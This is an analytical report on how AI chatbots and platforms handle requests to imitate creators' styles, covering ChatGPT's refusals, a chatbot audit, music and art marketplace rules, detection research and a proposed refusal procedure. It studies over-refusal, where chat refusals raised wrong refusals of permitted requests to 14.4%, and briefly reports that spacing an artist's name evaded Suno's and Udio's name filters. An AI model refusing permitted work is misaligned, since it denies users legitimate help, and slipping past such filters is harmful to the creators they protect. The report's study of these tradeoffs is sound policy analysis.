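Most of the journalists think OpenAI was protecting itself in court. Authors and publishers are suing it for training on their books, and The Next Web quotes a complaint that cites ChatGPT's "uncanny ability to generate text similar to" copyrighted work. Spider's Web connects the timing with the $1.5 billion that Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, has to pay authors in a case that had concluded the week before. That case concerned books that Anthropic had downloaded illegally, so a rule about style would not have saved Anthropic any money. The lawsuits against OpenAI are the likelier motive, because a chatbot that readily produces convincing imitations of Stephen King would help lawyers argue that it competes with him.

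A rule meant to limit legal risk has little reason to consider whether an imitation distorts an author's work, because distortion hardly affects that risk. An affectionate pastiche of a living novelist can be as useful to the authors' lawyers as a hostile one, and even a hostile imitation of Dickens poses little legal risk to OpenAI.

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Respect Creators and Their Rights" among its platform rules, which users and business customers can't switch off. The rule mainly concerns reproduction. If a user asks for the full lyrics of a recent song, the assistant should decline and offer a summary or a short excerpt. According to The Next Web, the December 2025 version of the Model Spec had no written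 rule about imitating a writer's style.

This makes the July change hard to evaluate. Over-refusal means refusing what the provider's own policy allows. If no policy mentions style, nobody outside the company can tell whether refusing to imitate Dickens's style was a mistake or the intended result. Novelists also can't tell whether the protection they seem to have gained will last beyond the next update.

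### The No Latency audit and the other chatbots

No Latency compared five chatbots and collected 35 responses, which would be seven for each if it divided them evenly. The results for named authors differed a great deal, according to The Next Web and Keverenge:

| Chatbot | Living authors | Dead authors |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (before the change) | Declined and redirected | Complied |
| Perplexity | Declined and redirected | Declined |
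| Claude | Complied, with caveats about originality | Not reported separately |
| Microsoft Copilot | Complied, with caveats about originality | Not reported separately |
| Google Gemini | Complied without caveats | Not reported separately |

Seven responses are too few to show how consistently any chatbot behaves, and the result for ChatGPT was out of date within two weeks. Still, the contrast between Perplexity and Gemini is too wide to be chance, and all five chatbots could evidently do the task. The Next Web takes the differences as a sign that companies are making policy choices, which seems right. A novelist's protection therefore depends on which chatbot a hostile reader uses.

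The caveats from Claude and Copilot label the text as an original imitation, but the user can delete them before posting it. They might help an honest user who would otherwise mistake the imitation for a quotation, but would not stop somebody who wanted to falsely attribute the words to a novelist.

Claude's behaviour fits what Anthropic has written about creators. In its January 2026 constitution, which describes how it wants Claude to behave, Anthropic asks the model to care about creators' rights and not help infringe them. It also asks Claude to recognise that most engagement with existing works, such as analysis, brief quotation and parody, can be legitimate and valuable. A request for a story in King's manner raises no difficulty under that passage, because imitating a style does not by itself infringe copyright. Anthropic also asks Claude to weigh possible harm to people outside the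 conversation, which gives it a reason to decline a racist story in a living author's voice. Claude would have to judge each case, because the constitution has no separate rule for style.

The audit varied the authors and the chatbots, but neither The Next Web nor Keverenge reports any test that varied the message, such as by requesting a warm story and a hateful one in the same living author's style. Such a test would show whether any provider already treats distortion differently in practice, whatever its written rules.

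### Marketplaces and portfolio sites

Unlike AI providers, platforms that host or sell creative work usually see the finished picture or song but not the request behind it. Adobe Stock, a marketplace for licensed pictures, still bars contributors from submitting AI images made with prompts that name artists, real known people or fictional characters. The rule applies to dead artists as well as living ones. In 2024 the estate of the photographer Ansel Adams, who died in 1984, publicly complained that the site was selling AI landscapes advertised as being in his style, and Adobe removed them under this policy.

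The Adams pictures were easy to find because the sellers had put his name in the listings. Adobe can search titles and keywords, but it can't see what a contributor typed into another company's generator. In practice, the rule mostly stops people from using an artist's name to sell pictures. This helps the illustrator because it keeps strangers from using her name to attract her customers. It would not stop someone from selling the fur traders a picture of a fox in a scarf for their leaflet, as long as the listing left out her name.

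ArtStation, a portfolio site popular with artists in games and film, introduced a "NoAI" tag in December 2022 after members filled its front page with images protesting AI. Artists could add the tag to their work to state that they did not consent to AI companies training on it. The tag does not affect what people do with a model that has already learned an artist's style.

A provider's rule can achieve little once a model is public. Stable Diffusion 2, released in late 2022, responded poorly to Greg Rutkowski's name, but a user later restored his style with an add-on published on Civitai, a site where hobbyists share fine-tuned image models. In May 2025 Civitai banned models that reproduce real people's likenesses, but not models that reproduce a living artist's painting style.

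### Music

Bandcamp, where musicians sell directly to listeners, has one of the strictest rules. In January 2026 it banned music made wholly or substantially with AI, along with any use of AI tools to impersonate other artists or styles. The words "or styles" are unusual, and it is unclear what they add, since impersonation normally involves a person, not a genre. They probably mean that a track can't use AI to sound like a recognisable act, even under another name. The rule doesn't stop a human singer from imitating an artist such as Tom Waits.

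Spotify and YouTube have focused on voices. Since September 2025, Spotify has allowed vocal impersonation only when the impersonated artist has authorised it. YouTube announced in 2023 that its music partners could ask it to remove AI songs that mimic an artist's singing or rapping voice. Both rules depend on consent, and neither requires the artist to show that listeners were misled or that the song was insulting. They would have covered "Heart on My Sleeve", which imitated the voices of Drake and The Weeknd, even after listeners knew it was fake.

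The song generators Suno and Udio block or replace musicians' names in prompts. Udio swapped names for words describing the genre and mood. Record companies that sued both firms in June 2024 showed how weak these measures were, as their staff had generated music close to Mariah Carey's by typing her name with a space between the letters. GEMA's case against Suno suggests that users may not need such a workaround.

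In late 2025, Udio made a deal with Universal and Suno made one with Warner, both major record labels. The deals will let musicians choose whether the new services may use their voices and music. This is much closer to the opt-in that Hutiri and colleagues propose than to a list of forbidden names, but it helps only artists who have a label to negotiate for them, not independent singers.

### Does any rule turn on distortion?

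None of these written rules depends on whether the output distorts a creator's style. Rules about names apply whether a request is friendly or hostile, and rules about hateful content apply regardless of style. A rule against distortion would have to combine the two and apply only when a particular message in a creator's style misrepresents or degrades that creator.

The rules are too broad for one test case and too narrow for the other. The living-artist rule applies to a satirist who names the illustrator and asks for her animals in mink coats, even though he is commenting on her. The fur traders can avoid that rule by describing her style without naming her, and a rule about hateful content would not stop them because a leaflet for fur coats is not hateful.

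OpenAI came closest to an integrity principle with people's faces and voices. Its video app Sora, released in September 2025, let people lend their likeness to others, and soon let them attach instructions, for example that nobody should put them in political videos. The illustrator would need the same control over the messages her drawings are used to convey, but OpenAI never offered it for a style.

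Sora also led to the clearest complaint about degradation. Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that his estate found disrespectful, and in October 2025, at the estate's request, OpenAI stopped the app from generating his likeness. The company acknowledged a strong free-speech interest in depicting historical figures but thought that families should ultimately control such uses. The estate's complaint concerned only the disrespectful videos. Blocking all depictions of King was simpler than judging each video, but it also ruled out respectful ones, such as a scene for a history lesson.

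In the table below, "yes" means that the feature can bring the rule into play.

| Rule | Name | Living status | Likeness or voice | Deception | Hostile content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's living-artist rule for images (2023 and 2025) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's rule on public figures in images (2025) | No | No | Yes, after an opt-out | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's rules on hateful images | No | No | No | No | Yes, in any style |
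| ChatGPT's refusal of authors' styles (July 2026) | Yes | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Perplexity's refusal of authors' styles | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Sora's conditions on a user's own likeness (2025) | No | Yes, in effect | Yes | No | Yes, if the user says so |
| Adobe Stock's rule on prompts | Yes | No | Yes, for known people | No | No |
| Bandcamp's rule on AI impersonation | No | No | Yes | Probably | No |
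| Spotify's rule on vocal impersonation | No | No | Yes, without permission | No | No |
| Suno's and Udio's filters on prompts | Yes | No | No | No | No |

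## Can a model tell influence, imitation and distortion apart?

A rule against distortion would be harder to apply than a list of names. The system would have to judge whether people will recognise the output as one particular person's manner, which distinguishes imitation from stylistic influence. It would also have to judge whether the content misrepresents or degrades that person, which distinguishes distortion from other imitation. Finally, it would have to judge whether the output will mislead people about who made or approved it, because that deception usually causes most of the harm.

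Current systems are fairly good at recognizing famous creators and identifying obvious jokes and insults. There is much less evidence on how well they identify messages that are objectionable only because of what a particular creator stands for. A provider can seldom predict whether an output will deceive people, because that depends on what the user does with it afterwards.

### Producing and recognising a personal manner

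AI can imitate an author's style closely enough to matter. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared AI with 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes at imitating 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Each writer got 20 sample passages by an author, a description of the author's voice and an outline of what to write, and wrote up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were given the same instructions.

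Readers then compared pairs of passages, one by a human and one by an AI, without knowing which was which. To judge style, they also saw the author's original and chose the closer imitation. The readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college graduates from an online panel. They made 10,920 judgements, half on style and half on quality.

When the AI worked from instructions alone, the trained writers strongly preferred the human imitations on style, with an odds ratio of 0.16 (1 means no preference, and a lower number favours the humans). The general readers had no clear preference (1.06). The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of 30 of the authors, all of them living, and both groups preferred the AI passages. The odds ratio rose to 8.16 for trained writers and 16.65 for general readers, which means that they would pick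 the AI passage as closer in style about 74% and 80% of the time.

Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81 per author, compared with about $25,000 for one of the trained writers. In UMSI News' *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), Dhillon names Tony Tulathimutte as an author whose voice the model still did not imitate well. He has written few books, and his fiction depends on transgressive humour, internet slang and sharp changes of tone. The models in the study are now well behind the best ones, so the results probably understate what a user can do today.

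The study compared imitators with each other and did not ask readers to name an author unaided. It also shows how much recognition depends on the reader. In the test with instructions alone, agreement about style was 0.58 among the trained writers and 0.10 among the general readers, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Most people may not recognize Atwood's style in a story that a critic would immediately connect with her.

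Programs can recognise a writer's style by a fairly simple method. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers train a separate model on each author and attribute a disputed text to the author whose model predicts its words with the smallest error. The method attributed the fifteenth Oz book to Ruth Plumly Thompson, its accepted author, although the publisher issued it under L. Frank Baum's name.

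*Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Moayeri, Basu and colleagues, 2024) treats style in pictures as a classification problem. On this approach, an artist has a recognisable style if a program can tell from a set of pictures who made them. The paper's tool, ArtSavant, combines two methods. DeepMatch classifies each picture and names an artist only if it attributes at least half of the set to that person. It recognised 89.3% of 372 artists. TagMatch labels pictures with terms such as "broad brushwork" and looks for combinations that only one artist uses. It was less accurate, at 61.6%, but a lawyer or judge could follow how it reached its answer.

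A provider usually has to judge one output at a time, and DeepMatch was only 72.8% accurate on single pictures. The researchers also prompted three image generators with the artists' names and found a high risk of style copying for only about 20% of the artists. That figure is for generators from 2024 and simple prompts.

Su, Shechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images*, tested whether programs could tell from a picture which artist its prompt had named, a task closer to what a provider or platform needs. Most of their 1.95 million pictures were generated from prompts naming artists, 110 in all. No method exceeded 91% accuracy. Long, realistic prompts made the task harder because the other instructions diluted the artist's style. When the question was only whether a prompt had named any artist, the best methods were right about 92% of the time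 for simple prompts and 71% for complex ones, against 50% for guessing. Training on pictures from one generator did little to help with pictures from another.

A provider doesn't need such a tool when the prompt names the illustrator, but it would need one when a user describes her wobbly line without naming her. A marketplace like Adobe Stock would need one for nearly every upload.

### When two artists look alike

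Many of these tools convert a picture into a long list of numbers and score how closely two lists match. Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, tested whether a high score really points to one artist. For each of 89 artists he calculated two values:

1. The typical (median) similarity between two works by that artist.
2. The typical similarity between that artist's works and those of the closest other artist.

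The discrimination gap is the similarity among an artist's own works minus their similarity to another artist's works. If it is negative, the artist's works resemble the other artist's more than they resemble each other. For the Russian landscape painter Isaac Levitan, the similarity among his own works was 0.289 and their similarity to Ivan Shishkin's was 0.319, a gap of −0.030.

The gap was negative for 20 of the 89 artists. Frochte then scored pictures that four image generators had made in the style of eight artists. The intended artist came first in 88 of 95 cases for the four artists with a positive gap, but in 1 of 92 for the four with a negative gap. Fine-tuning a generator on the artist did not solve the problem.

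Frochte points out that a negative gap isn't necessarily an error, since two painters of one school can be very similar. But the problem grows with the size of the collection, because adding an artist can turn a positive gap negative but never the reverse. In a collection of 1,639 artists, the gap was negative for 39.4%. A provider that extended protection from a few hundred famous names to every webcomic artist would find more and more artists it couldn't tell apart. The score also doesn't account for fame, which largely determines which artist readers think of.

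Artists don't always recognise their own style in AI imitations either. Dinu, Mihail and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Back with a Copy*, uploaded works by twelve contemporary artists to Gemini, asked it for pastiches and had the artists rate how far they recognised their own visual language in the results. The average rating was 4.99 out of 10, 1.41 points higher than ChatGPT's in an earlier round. Gemini's pastiches sometimes drifted towards famous styles such as Egon Schiele's. The averages are rough because the study included only twelve artists, most from one gallery, but they suggest that AI pastiches of less famous artists often fall somewhere between influence and imitation.

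### Recognising mockery and contempt

Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that companies might train general models on copyrighted books if they stop the models from producing "non-parodic imitations" of individual authors. A system under that rule would have to recognise parody, and the evidence for text is encouraging. *Analyzing Political Parody in Social Media* (2020) describes programs trained to tell politicians' tweets from those of parody accounts. The best scored 89.7% on people absent from its training data, on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms.

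The strongest models can also explain satire. In *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026) gave models satirical news from *The Onion* and an Australian equivalent, the *Betoota Advocate*. On 100 Australian articles, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 4.08 and 4.48 out of 5 for identifying the real target, and above 4.9 for explaining the satire. Four small open models scored around 2 for identifying the target, often because they repeated the invented events as fact.

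One AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, gave all these marks. All the articles were satirical, so the test doesn't show whether a model can tell satire from sincere text. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (2026) tested this on sentences that mix languages. The best open model was right about 62% of the time unaided and 74% after fine-tuning.

Satire in pictures is harder for models. *SatireDecoder* (Jiang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports that models often misread a satirical image because they miss how its parts relate to each other. Dinu and colleagues found an example in *Pioneers*, where the Romanian artist Ciprian Mureşan showed communist youth as rebels and villains to mock the propaganda of the 1980s. Both Gemini and ChatGPT turned them into ordinary patriotic drummers.

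The researchers had asked for a friendly pastiche, and Mureşan had lent the work for that purpose, but the result reversed what his picture conveys. He could reasonably mind this more than a clumsy copy, even though the imitation wasn't made to misrepresent him and so isn't a distortion in that sense. A filter that screened for hostile requests would have allowed it.

Contempt often depends on who is speaking. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) examined slurs that some members of the insulted groups have reclaimed, so that the same word can express pride or hatred. The study compared how eight AI systems and an older moderation tool judged 300 social media posts with how people from those communities judged them. No system agreed with the communities reliably. Adding explicit definitions to the prompt changed the reasons the systems gave more than their decisions.

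The systems included GPT-4o and others of its generation, so newer ones may do better. The finding about definitions is still a warning for any provider that hopes to solve the problem by carefully defining distortion in its policy. A system can't learn from a definition whether a satirist or a fur trader is asking for the illustrator's animals in mink coats. *FakeSpotter* (2026) describes the same limit in tools that detect misinformation, which can't reliably separate it from satire by the words alone because the two share surface features but have opposite purposes.

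The fur leaflet is harder because the system must also connect fur with the illustrator's campaign. If she is famous, a current model may have that information from training or find it by searching the web. For the webcomic artist with five thousand readers, there may be nothing to find. The less obvious cases depend on judging what a living creator would reject, and none of these experiments measures how well a model can do that. The racist cartoon is easier because a model can recognise that it is degrading without any information about the illustrator.

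### What a provider cannot see

When a user asks for a story or picture, the provider has the request, any uploaded files and perhaps the earlier conversation. It doesn't know where the user will publish the result, under whose name, or with what label. Suppose a user asks for a short story in Stephen King's style in which the narrator praises a politician whom King opposes. The user might read it aloud at a party, post it as "an AI parody of Stephen King", or put King's name on it and sell it online. The text is the same in all three cases, but only the third falsely attributes it to King.

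Judges in false-attribution cases rely on how the work was presented to readers, information that isn't available when a model generates text. The heading and photograph that counted against the *Evening Standard* in Alan Clark's case don't exist when a user asks for a diary entry in Clark's voice. The provider could ask about the user's plans, but a dishonest user would lie, and an honest one might later change them.

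Harassment can also depend on facts that only the victim knows. OpenAI acknowledged in its March 2025 image card that users may find ways to bully someone with a picture whose meaning only the recipient would understand. An example would be a hostile picture in an illustrator's own style that a user sends only to her.

A provider can at least estimate how easily an output would pass for a real work by the artist, but the tools for this are weak. In *Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation in Art*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) showed six models almost 40,000 paintings by 128 artists, together with AI imitations, and asked whether each was a real painting by a named artist. Pixtral-12B tended to answer yes whatever the name. GPT-4.1-mini almost always answered no, so it was good at rejecting imitations but useless for confirming originals. None of the six identified the *Mona Lisa* as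 a genuine Leonardo.

Imitations made with Stable Diffusion misled most of the models more often when the question named the imitated painter than when it named a random one. Most models easily rejected the imitations from two other generators. These were mostly small models, and better ones have appeared since. A provider needs to know whether ordinary viewers will mistake an imitation for the painter's own work, and even a perfect detector would not show that.

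Chakrabarty and colleagues' results suggest that readers and platforms will have trouble identifying AI imitations in text. Pangram, a leading AI detector, flagged 97% of the passages that models wrote from instructions alone, but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned models. A publisher's software would therefore be least likely to catch the fine-tuned models' passages, which readers found closest in style.

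### How often safeguards refuse harmless requests

OpenAI's image card includes a rare measurement of how often extra caution leads a system to refuse allowed requests. The company tested its safeguards in a basic configuration, with only the programs that block forbidden prompts and pictures, and again with the chat model's own refusals added. The table shows the share of cases without a forbidden output, and the share in which the system did not refuse a request that OpenAI's policy allows.

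| Test set | No forbidden output: basic → with chat refusals | No wrong refusal: basic → with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from human testers trying to break the rules | 0.955 → 0.971 | 0.941 → 0.856 |
| Prompts from automated testing | 0.969 → 0.975 | 0.899 → 0.830 |
| Realistic prompts | 0.929 → 0.932 | 0.996 → 0.993 |
| Human testers' prompts on violent, abusive or hateful images | 0.914 → 0.952 | 0.917 → 0.795 |

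On the human testers' prompts, chat refusals cut forbidden outputs from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised over-refusal from 5.9% to 14.4%. That tradeoff is worthwhile only if a wrong refusal is much less bad than a forbidden picture.

The testers chose difficult prompts, though, and on realistic ones the system wrongly refused only 0.7%. Most requests for a living artist's style would be easy, such as a birthday card. The difficult ones would resemble the prompts in the last row of the table, where over-refusal reached 20.5%, because a satirist's request can look much like a bigot's.

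The figures cover OpenAI's image policies as a whole, not artists' styles specifically. A proper test for style would need many harmless requests that look like distortions. *OVERT* (2025) includes similar prompts for ordinary safety rules, with 4,600 harmless prompts that tend to trigger refusals and 1,785 unsafe ones, in nine categories.

### A million requests

Even a fairly accurate filter can be wrong most of the times it refuses. Suppose users make 1,000,000 named-style requests, all naming living creators, and 5,000 of them are distortions. A filter catches 90% of the distortions and wrongly flags 3% of the other requests. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any filter for something rare:

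1. The filter refuses 90% of the 5,000 distortions, which is 4,500, and misses 500.
2. It also refuses 3% of the 995,000 harmless requests, which is 29,850.
3. It therefore refuses 34,350 requests in total, and 4,500 of those refusals are right, or about 13%.

If *p* is the share of requests that are distortions, *c* the share of distortions the filter catches and *w* the share of harmless requests it wrongly flags, the proportion of refusals that are correct is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*w*). When *p* is small, this proportion depends far more on *w* than on *c*. Catching every distortion would raise it only to 14%. For half of its refusals to be correct, the filter would have to cut *w* from 3% to about 0.45%.

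The next table uses the same 5,000 distortions with different filters. Two rows use wrong-refusal rates from OpenAI's tests, and the last row shows a rule that refuses every request naming a living creator.

| Filter | Distortions refused | Harmless requests refused | Refusals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 3% | 4,500 | 29,850 | 13% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.7% (realistic prompts) | 4,500 | 6,965 | 39% |
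| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 14.4% (human testers' prompts) | 4,500 | 143,280 | 3% |
| Refuses everything | 5,000 | 995,000 | 0.5% |

Compared with a blanket living-artist rule, the filter spares 965,150 people a pointless refusal and lets through 500 more distortions. Only 13% of the requests it flags are distortions, though, and the people it wrongly accuses of malice will be annoyed. That share depends on how common distortions are, and would rise to 61% if 50,000 of the million requests were distortions.

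The invented filter is probably optimistic. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues report that trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets from a single day and found 0.29% hateful, close to the 0.5% in the example. No setting of the automatic detectors caught most of the hateful tweets without also flagging many harmless ones. GPT-5.1 caught a large share only by flagging a great many harmless tweets. When the best detectors ranked tweets by how hateful they seemed, the top 3.2% contained about half of the hateful ones. The invented filter flags a similar share of requests, 3.4%, but catches 90% of those it should refuse. If it caught only half, about 8% of its refusals would be right.

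Tonneau and colleagues conclude that such detectors are more useful for choosing what human reviewers should look at than for deciding cases alone. Human review suits a platform that receives a complaint about a published picture, but not a chatbot whose user expects a picture within a minute. The chatbot's provider could instead have a stronger model check the refusals. If that model cleared 90% of the harmless requests among the 34,350 and still refused 95% of the distortions, 4,275 of the remaining 7,260 refusals would be right, or 59%. That assumes the second model can correct the first one's mistakes, which is doubtful when both lack the same facts, as when the filter flags the satirist's fox in a mink coat because it can't tell who is asking.

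## What would a refusal policy based on the right of integrity look like?

If most requests a filter flags are harmless, a provider can't sensibly refuse them all. A policy based on the right of integrity also needs milder responses and a way to choose a response to each request. Several people have proposed applying moral rights, or something close to them, to AI imitation. Their proposals help with parts of such a policy, but none includes a test for distortion.

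### Proposals for new rights

*We need a new moral right*, an article in the British trade magazine The Bookseller, calls for a new right against AI works that mimic real authors, arguing that the existing British rights to attribution and against false attribution fall short. Those rights do fall short for an openly labelled imitation, which attributes nothing falsely. But a right against all mimicry would cover an affectionate pastiche as well as a hateful one.

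Geddes (2026) would have Congress strengthen attribution without changing the standard for copyright infringement. For example, AI companies might have to disclose copyrighted training data in each output's metadata, so that people who liked a style could find its creators. This might bring the illustrator new readers when someone shares a forest scene. It would be perverse for the racist cartoon, because she would be listed in the file's metadata as a source. Hutiri and colleagues add that tracing an output back to particular training samples is technically difficult.

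The most detailed text is U.S. Congress' *CREATOR Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Beth Van Duyne introduced in the House in June with two colleagues. It closely resembles the right that Adobe asked for in 2023. Under the bill, an AI-generated still image is a "stylistic impersonation" if it meets two conditions:

1. Somebody set out to emulate visual characteristics that the public associates with a particular artist.
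2. The picture combines those characteristics in a way that is likely to mislead a reasonable viewer about its source or the artist's approval, or to affect the market for the artist's work.

The bill does not mention honour or reputation. A company that sold harmless forest scenes in the illustrator's style could easily be liable, because the prints would compete with hers. Somebody who posted a clearly labelled racist cartoon in her style would be liable only if it affected her sales.

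The illustrator could also sell the new right. If she assigned it to her publisher, the publisher could license her style to the fur traders, and the bill would give her no ground to object. The right of integrity, by contrast, stays with the author after such a sale. The bill therefore protects style through an economic right.

The procedure in the next part is therefore this report's own. Its questions come from the court cases and partly from the bill's definitions. Their order and the response to each answer have no published source, and no court, legislature or AI company has adopted them.

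### Four questions about a request

1. Would people recognise a particular living creator's manner in the output? If not, comply. If they would recognise a dead creator's, go straight to question 4.
2. Would the creator reasonably find this use of their manner degrading, or does it give a false account of what they stand for? If neither, go to question 4.
3. Is the piece openly parody, criticism or scholarship? If so, comply with a label and check question 4. If not, imagine the same request without the creator's manner. Redirect if that request would be acceptable, and refuse if it wouldn't.
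4. Could the output pass as the creator's own? If so, leave out their name and signature, and put a label in the piece itself. Refuse any request to present it as genuine. If it couldn't pass, comply.

The question about recognition replaces the legal requirement that there be a work. A user can identify the illustrator by typing her name, uploading her pages or describing her wobbly line and hollow trees closely enough. The CREATOR Act also counts a reference to an artist's distinctive characteristics as identifying the artist. One of its sponsors called the standard an "ordinary observer test" in Axios' *Bipartisan members introduce new bill to protect creators from AI style theft* (2026). That is probably the right standard for a provider too, since similarity scores often can't distinguish two painters of the same school.

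The refusal procedure still leaves doubtful cases. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Politico that "style" is ambiguous because some of its elements are common to a genre (Futurism). In *Will the CREATOR Act protect artists from AI theft?* (Conway, 2026), the lawyer Irina Tarsis complains that the bill doesn't explain how to identify someone's style. Conway notes that this will probably favour famous artists. The refusal procedure has the same weakness. In a doubtful case the system should treat the request as stylistic influence and comply, because refusing would protect genres.

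The word "reasonably" in question 2 comes from the Canadian ruling on Michael Snow's geese. Some uses, such as racist propaganda, would degrade almost any creator. Others, such as the fur leaflet, are degrading only because of a position the creator has taken publicly, so the system has to know that position. A creator's objection to AI imitation in general, such as Nick Cave's, doesn't count, since it would rule out every request.

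Anyone applying the policy has to check whether a request is for parody before refusing it, because successful satire nearly always offends its target. The last check is whether the imitation could pass as genuine. It applies to parody too, because a parody can look too real, as the *Evening Standard*'s column about Alan Clark did.

A label should be part of the heading or the picture, where it is harder to crop off, and should make clear that the imitated illustrator didn't make the piece. "Not by" followed by the illustrator's name is clearer than "in the style of", which readers could mistake for a credit. Fan artists already use similar disclaimers, and Kyi and colleagues mention legal scholarship on fans who use them as a form of attribution.

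### Eight requests

The table compares the procedure with a living-artist rule that also covers writers, and with having no rule about style. In the last column, the provider still has its general rules on hate, sexual content and deception.

| Request | Integrity procedure | Living-artist rule | No rule about style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday card with the illustrator's woods | Comply, unsigned | Redirect | Comply |
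| School pastiche of a living novelist | Comply with a label | Redirect | Comply |
| Satire of the illustrator's own politics | Comply with a label | Redirect | Comply |
| Hate propaganda in a children's illustrator's manner | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Sexual story in a living children's author's voice | Redirect | Redirect | Comply, if the service writes erotica |
| "Leaked" unpublished chapter by a living novelist | Drop the name and the claim, and label it as fan fiction | Redirect | Comply, unless a rule on deception applies |
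| Fur leaflet in the illustrator's manner | Redirect, if her campaign is known | Redirect, if the user names her | Comply |
| Cartoon about a housing minister in the illustrator's manner | Comply with a label | Redirect | Comply |

The birthday card is the easiest case. The family will recognise the illustrator's style, but nobody will think she drew a card that came out of a home printer. The system only has to leave out her signature, unlike ChatGPT, which added real cartoonists' signatures.

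A pupil whose class is studying how a living novelist writes might ask for a 300-word pastiche. This would not degrade the novelist, so the system could write it without deciding whether homework counts as scholarship. The pastiche would only need a heading such as "A pastiche, not by" followed by the novelist's name. If the pupil hands it in as his own work, that is a matter for the teacher.

A satirist might ask for an illustrator's woodland animals in mink coats because he thinks she is a hypocrite. She would hate the drawing, and it contradicts what she stands for, but the system would draw and label it because it is criticism of her. Defamation law covers invented facts, such as a caption claiming that she secretly owns a fur farm, and a provider can refuse to invent them without any rule about style.

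All three policies would refuse a request for hate propaganda in the illustrator's style, because the propaganda would be hateful without the style and a general rule already forbids it. If a historian asks how 4chan users turned Sarah Andersen's comics into propaganda, the system can explain the edits without producing new ones. OpenAI's Joanne Jang makes a similar distinction in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. She opposes a complete ban on swastikas because they can appear in educational contexts, and says OpenAI is working on better ways to recognise harmful uses.

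Whether the system would write a sexual story in an author's style depends on the author. A novelist whose own books are explicit may mind the competition, but an explicit imitation hardly misrepresents her, so the system could write one for an adult wherever the service allows erotica. An explicit imitation of a children's author would misrepresent her badly, much like the pornographic adaptation in WIPO's *Guide*, so the system would write the scene without imitating her style. If the user wanted the author herself to appear in the scene, rules about sexual depictions of real people would apply first.

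The chapter may be harmless, or even flattering, but the claim that the novelist wrote it is false. The system can therefore write the chapter, label it as fan fiction and leave out the "leaked manuscript" part. It should refuse to forge an accompanying editor's note. If the chapter uses her characters and plot, the provider also faces a copyright question that this procedure doesn't settle. The question about passing as genuine applies to dead creators too, because the fake would deceive readers just as much if the novelist were dead.

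Suppose fur traders ask for a cheerful leaflet in the style of an illustrator who campaigns against fur. If the system draws it in another style, the traders still get their leaflet and lose only the imitation of her work, which was the only part of the request that gave anyone a special complaint. If the system can't find out that she campaigns against fur, it will draw the leaflet in her style, and she will have to complain later.

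In the last request, a cartoonist wants a picture of the illustrator's fox family being evicted by a badger who resembles the housing minister. He is using her style to make the eviction look crueller, not to comment on her. Most people would not think this degrades her, so the system complies and notes that she had no part in it. It would redirect the request if she had publicly supported the minister's policy, and refuse it if the joke were that the foxes are foreign. The parody exclusion in the CREATOR Act covers only satire about the artist or her visual characteristics, so this cartoonist would have to rely on a more general exclusion for commentary. A provider that copied the bill's wording could block much ordinary political satire.

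The procedure mostly permits more than a living-artist rule would. It allows four requests that the rule would redirect, and the novelist's fan gets a chapter. Compared with having no rule, it withholds a creator's style in two cases and adds labels in four others. These eight requests aren't a representative sample, since most real requests would resemble the birthday card.

### What to leave to the model, the terms and complaints

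A model can handle whatever it can judge from the request alone. It can leave out signatures, add labels, recognise obvious hate and ask the user about the purpose when it is unclear. A dishonest user will lie, but a satirist can easily explain himself. Because most flagged requests are harmless, the model should redirect users without accusing them. A user whose harmless request for foxes is wrongly redirected to another style loses much less than one who is refused and lectured.

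Users would also need to be able to read the rule. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presents the 2025 version of the Model Spec as covering every reason the company intends its models to refuse. Yet the December 2025 version contained no rule that explained ChatGPT's later refusals to imitate writers. A provider that adopted the procedure could publish the four questions with examples like these eight, so that outsiders could test whether the model followed them.

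The provider's terms of use are suited to misuse that happens after the model has produced an output. They can forbid users to remove a label, present an output as the creator's work or advertise with the creator's name. A provider can't monitor for this, but after a complaint it can check its records and close the account. If the user asked for a "leaked" chapter and posted it as real, the request is good evidence of the user's intent. The terms bind only users, though, and the person who crops the label off a cartoon may never have used the system.

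Complaints after publication suit issues that nobody can assess in advance. By then the creator has seen the piece, and a reviewer can see who published it, where, and with what label. For a webcomic artist with five thousand readers, whose views on imitation the model probably can't find, a complaint may be the only protection that works.

The CREATOR Act contains a fairly complete model for handling complaints:

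- The artist's notice identifies the artist and the material, and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised.
- The platform must act quickly to remove the material, or it may become liable. It has no duty to search for impersonations itself.
- The user can object under penalty of perjury. The platform may then restore the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the complainant has gone to court.
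- Anyone who knowingly makes a false complaint owes at least $5,000 in damages, plus the other side's losses and legal fees.

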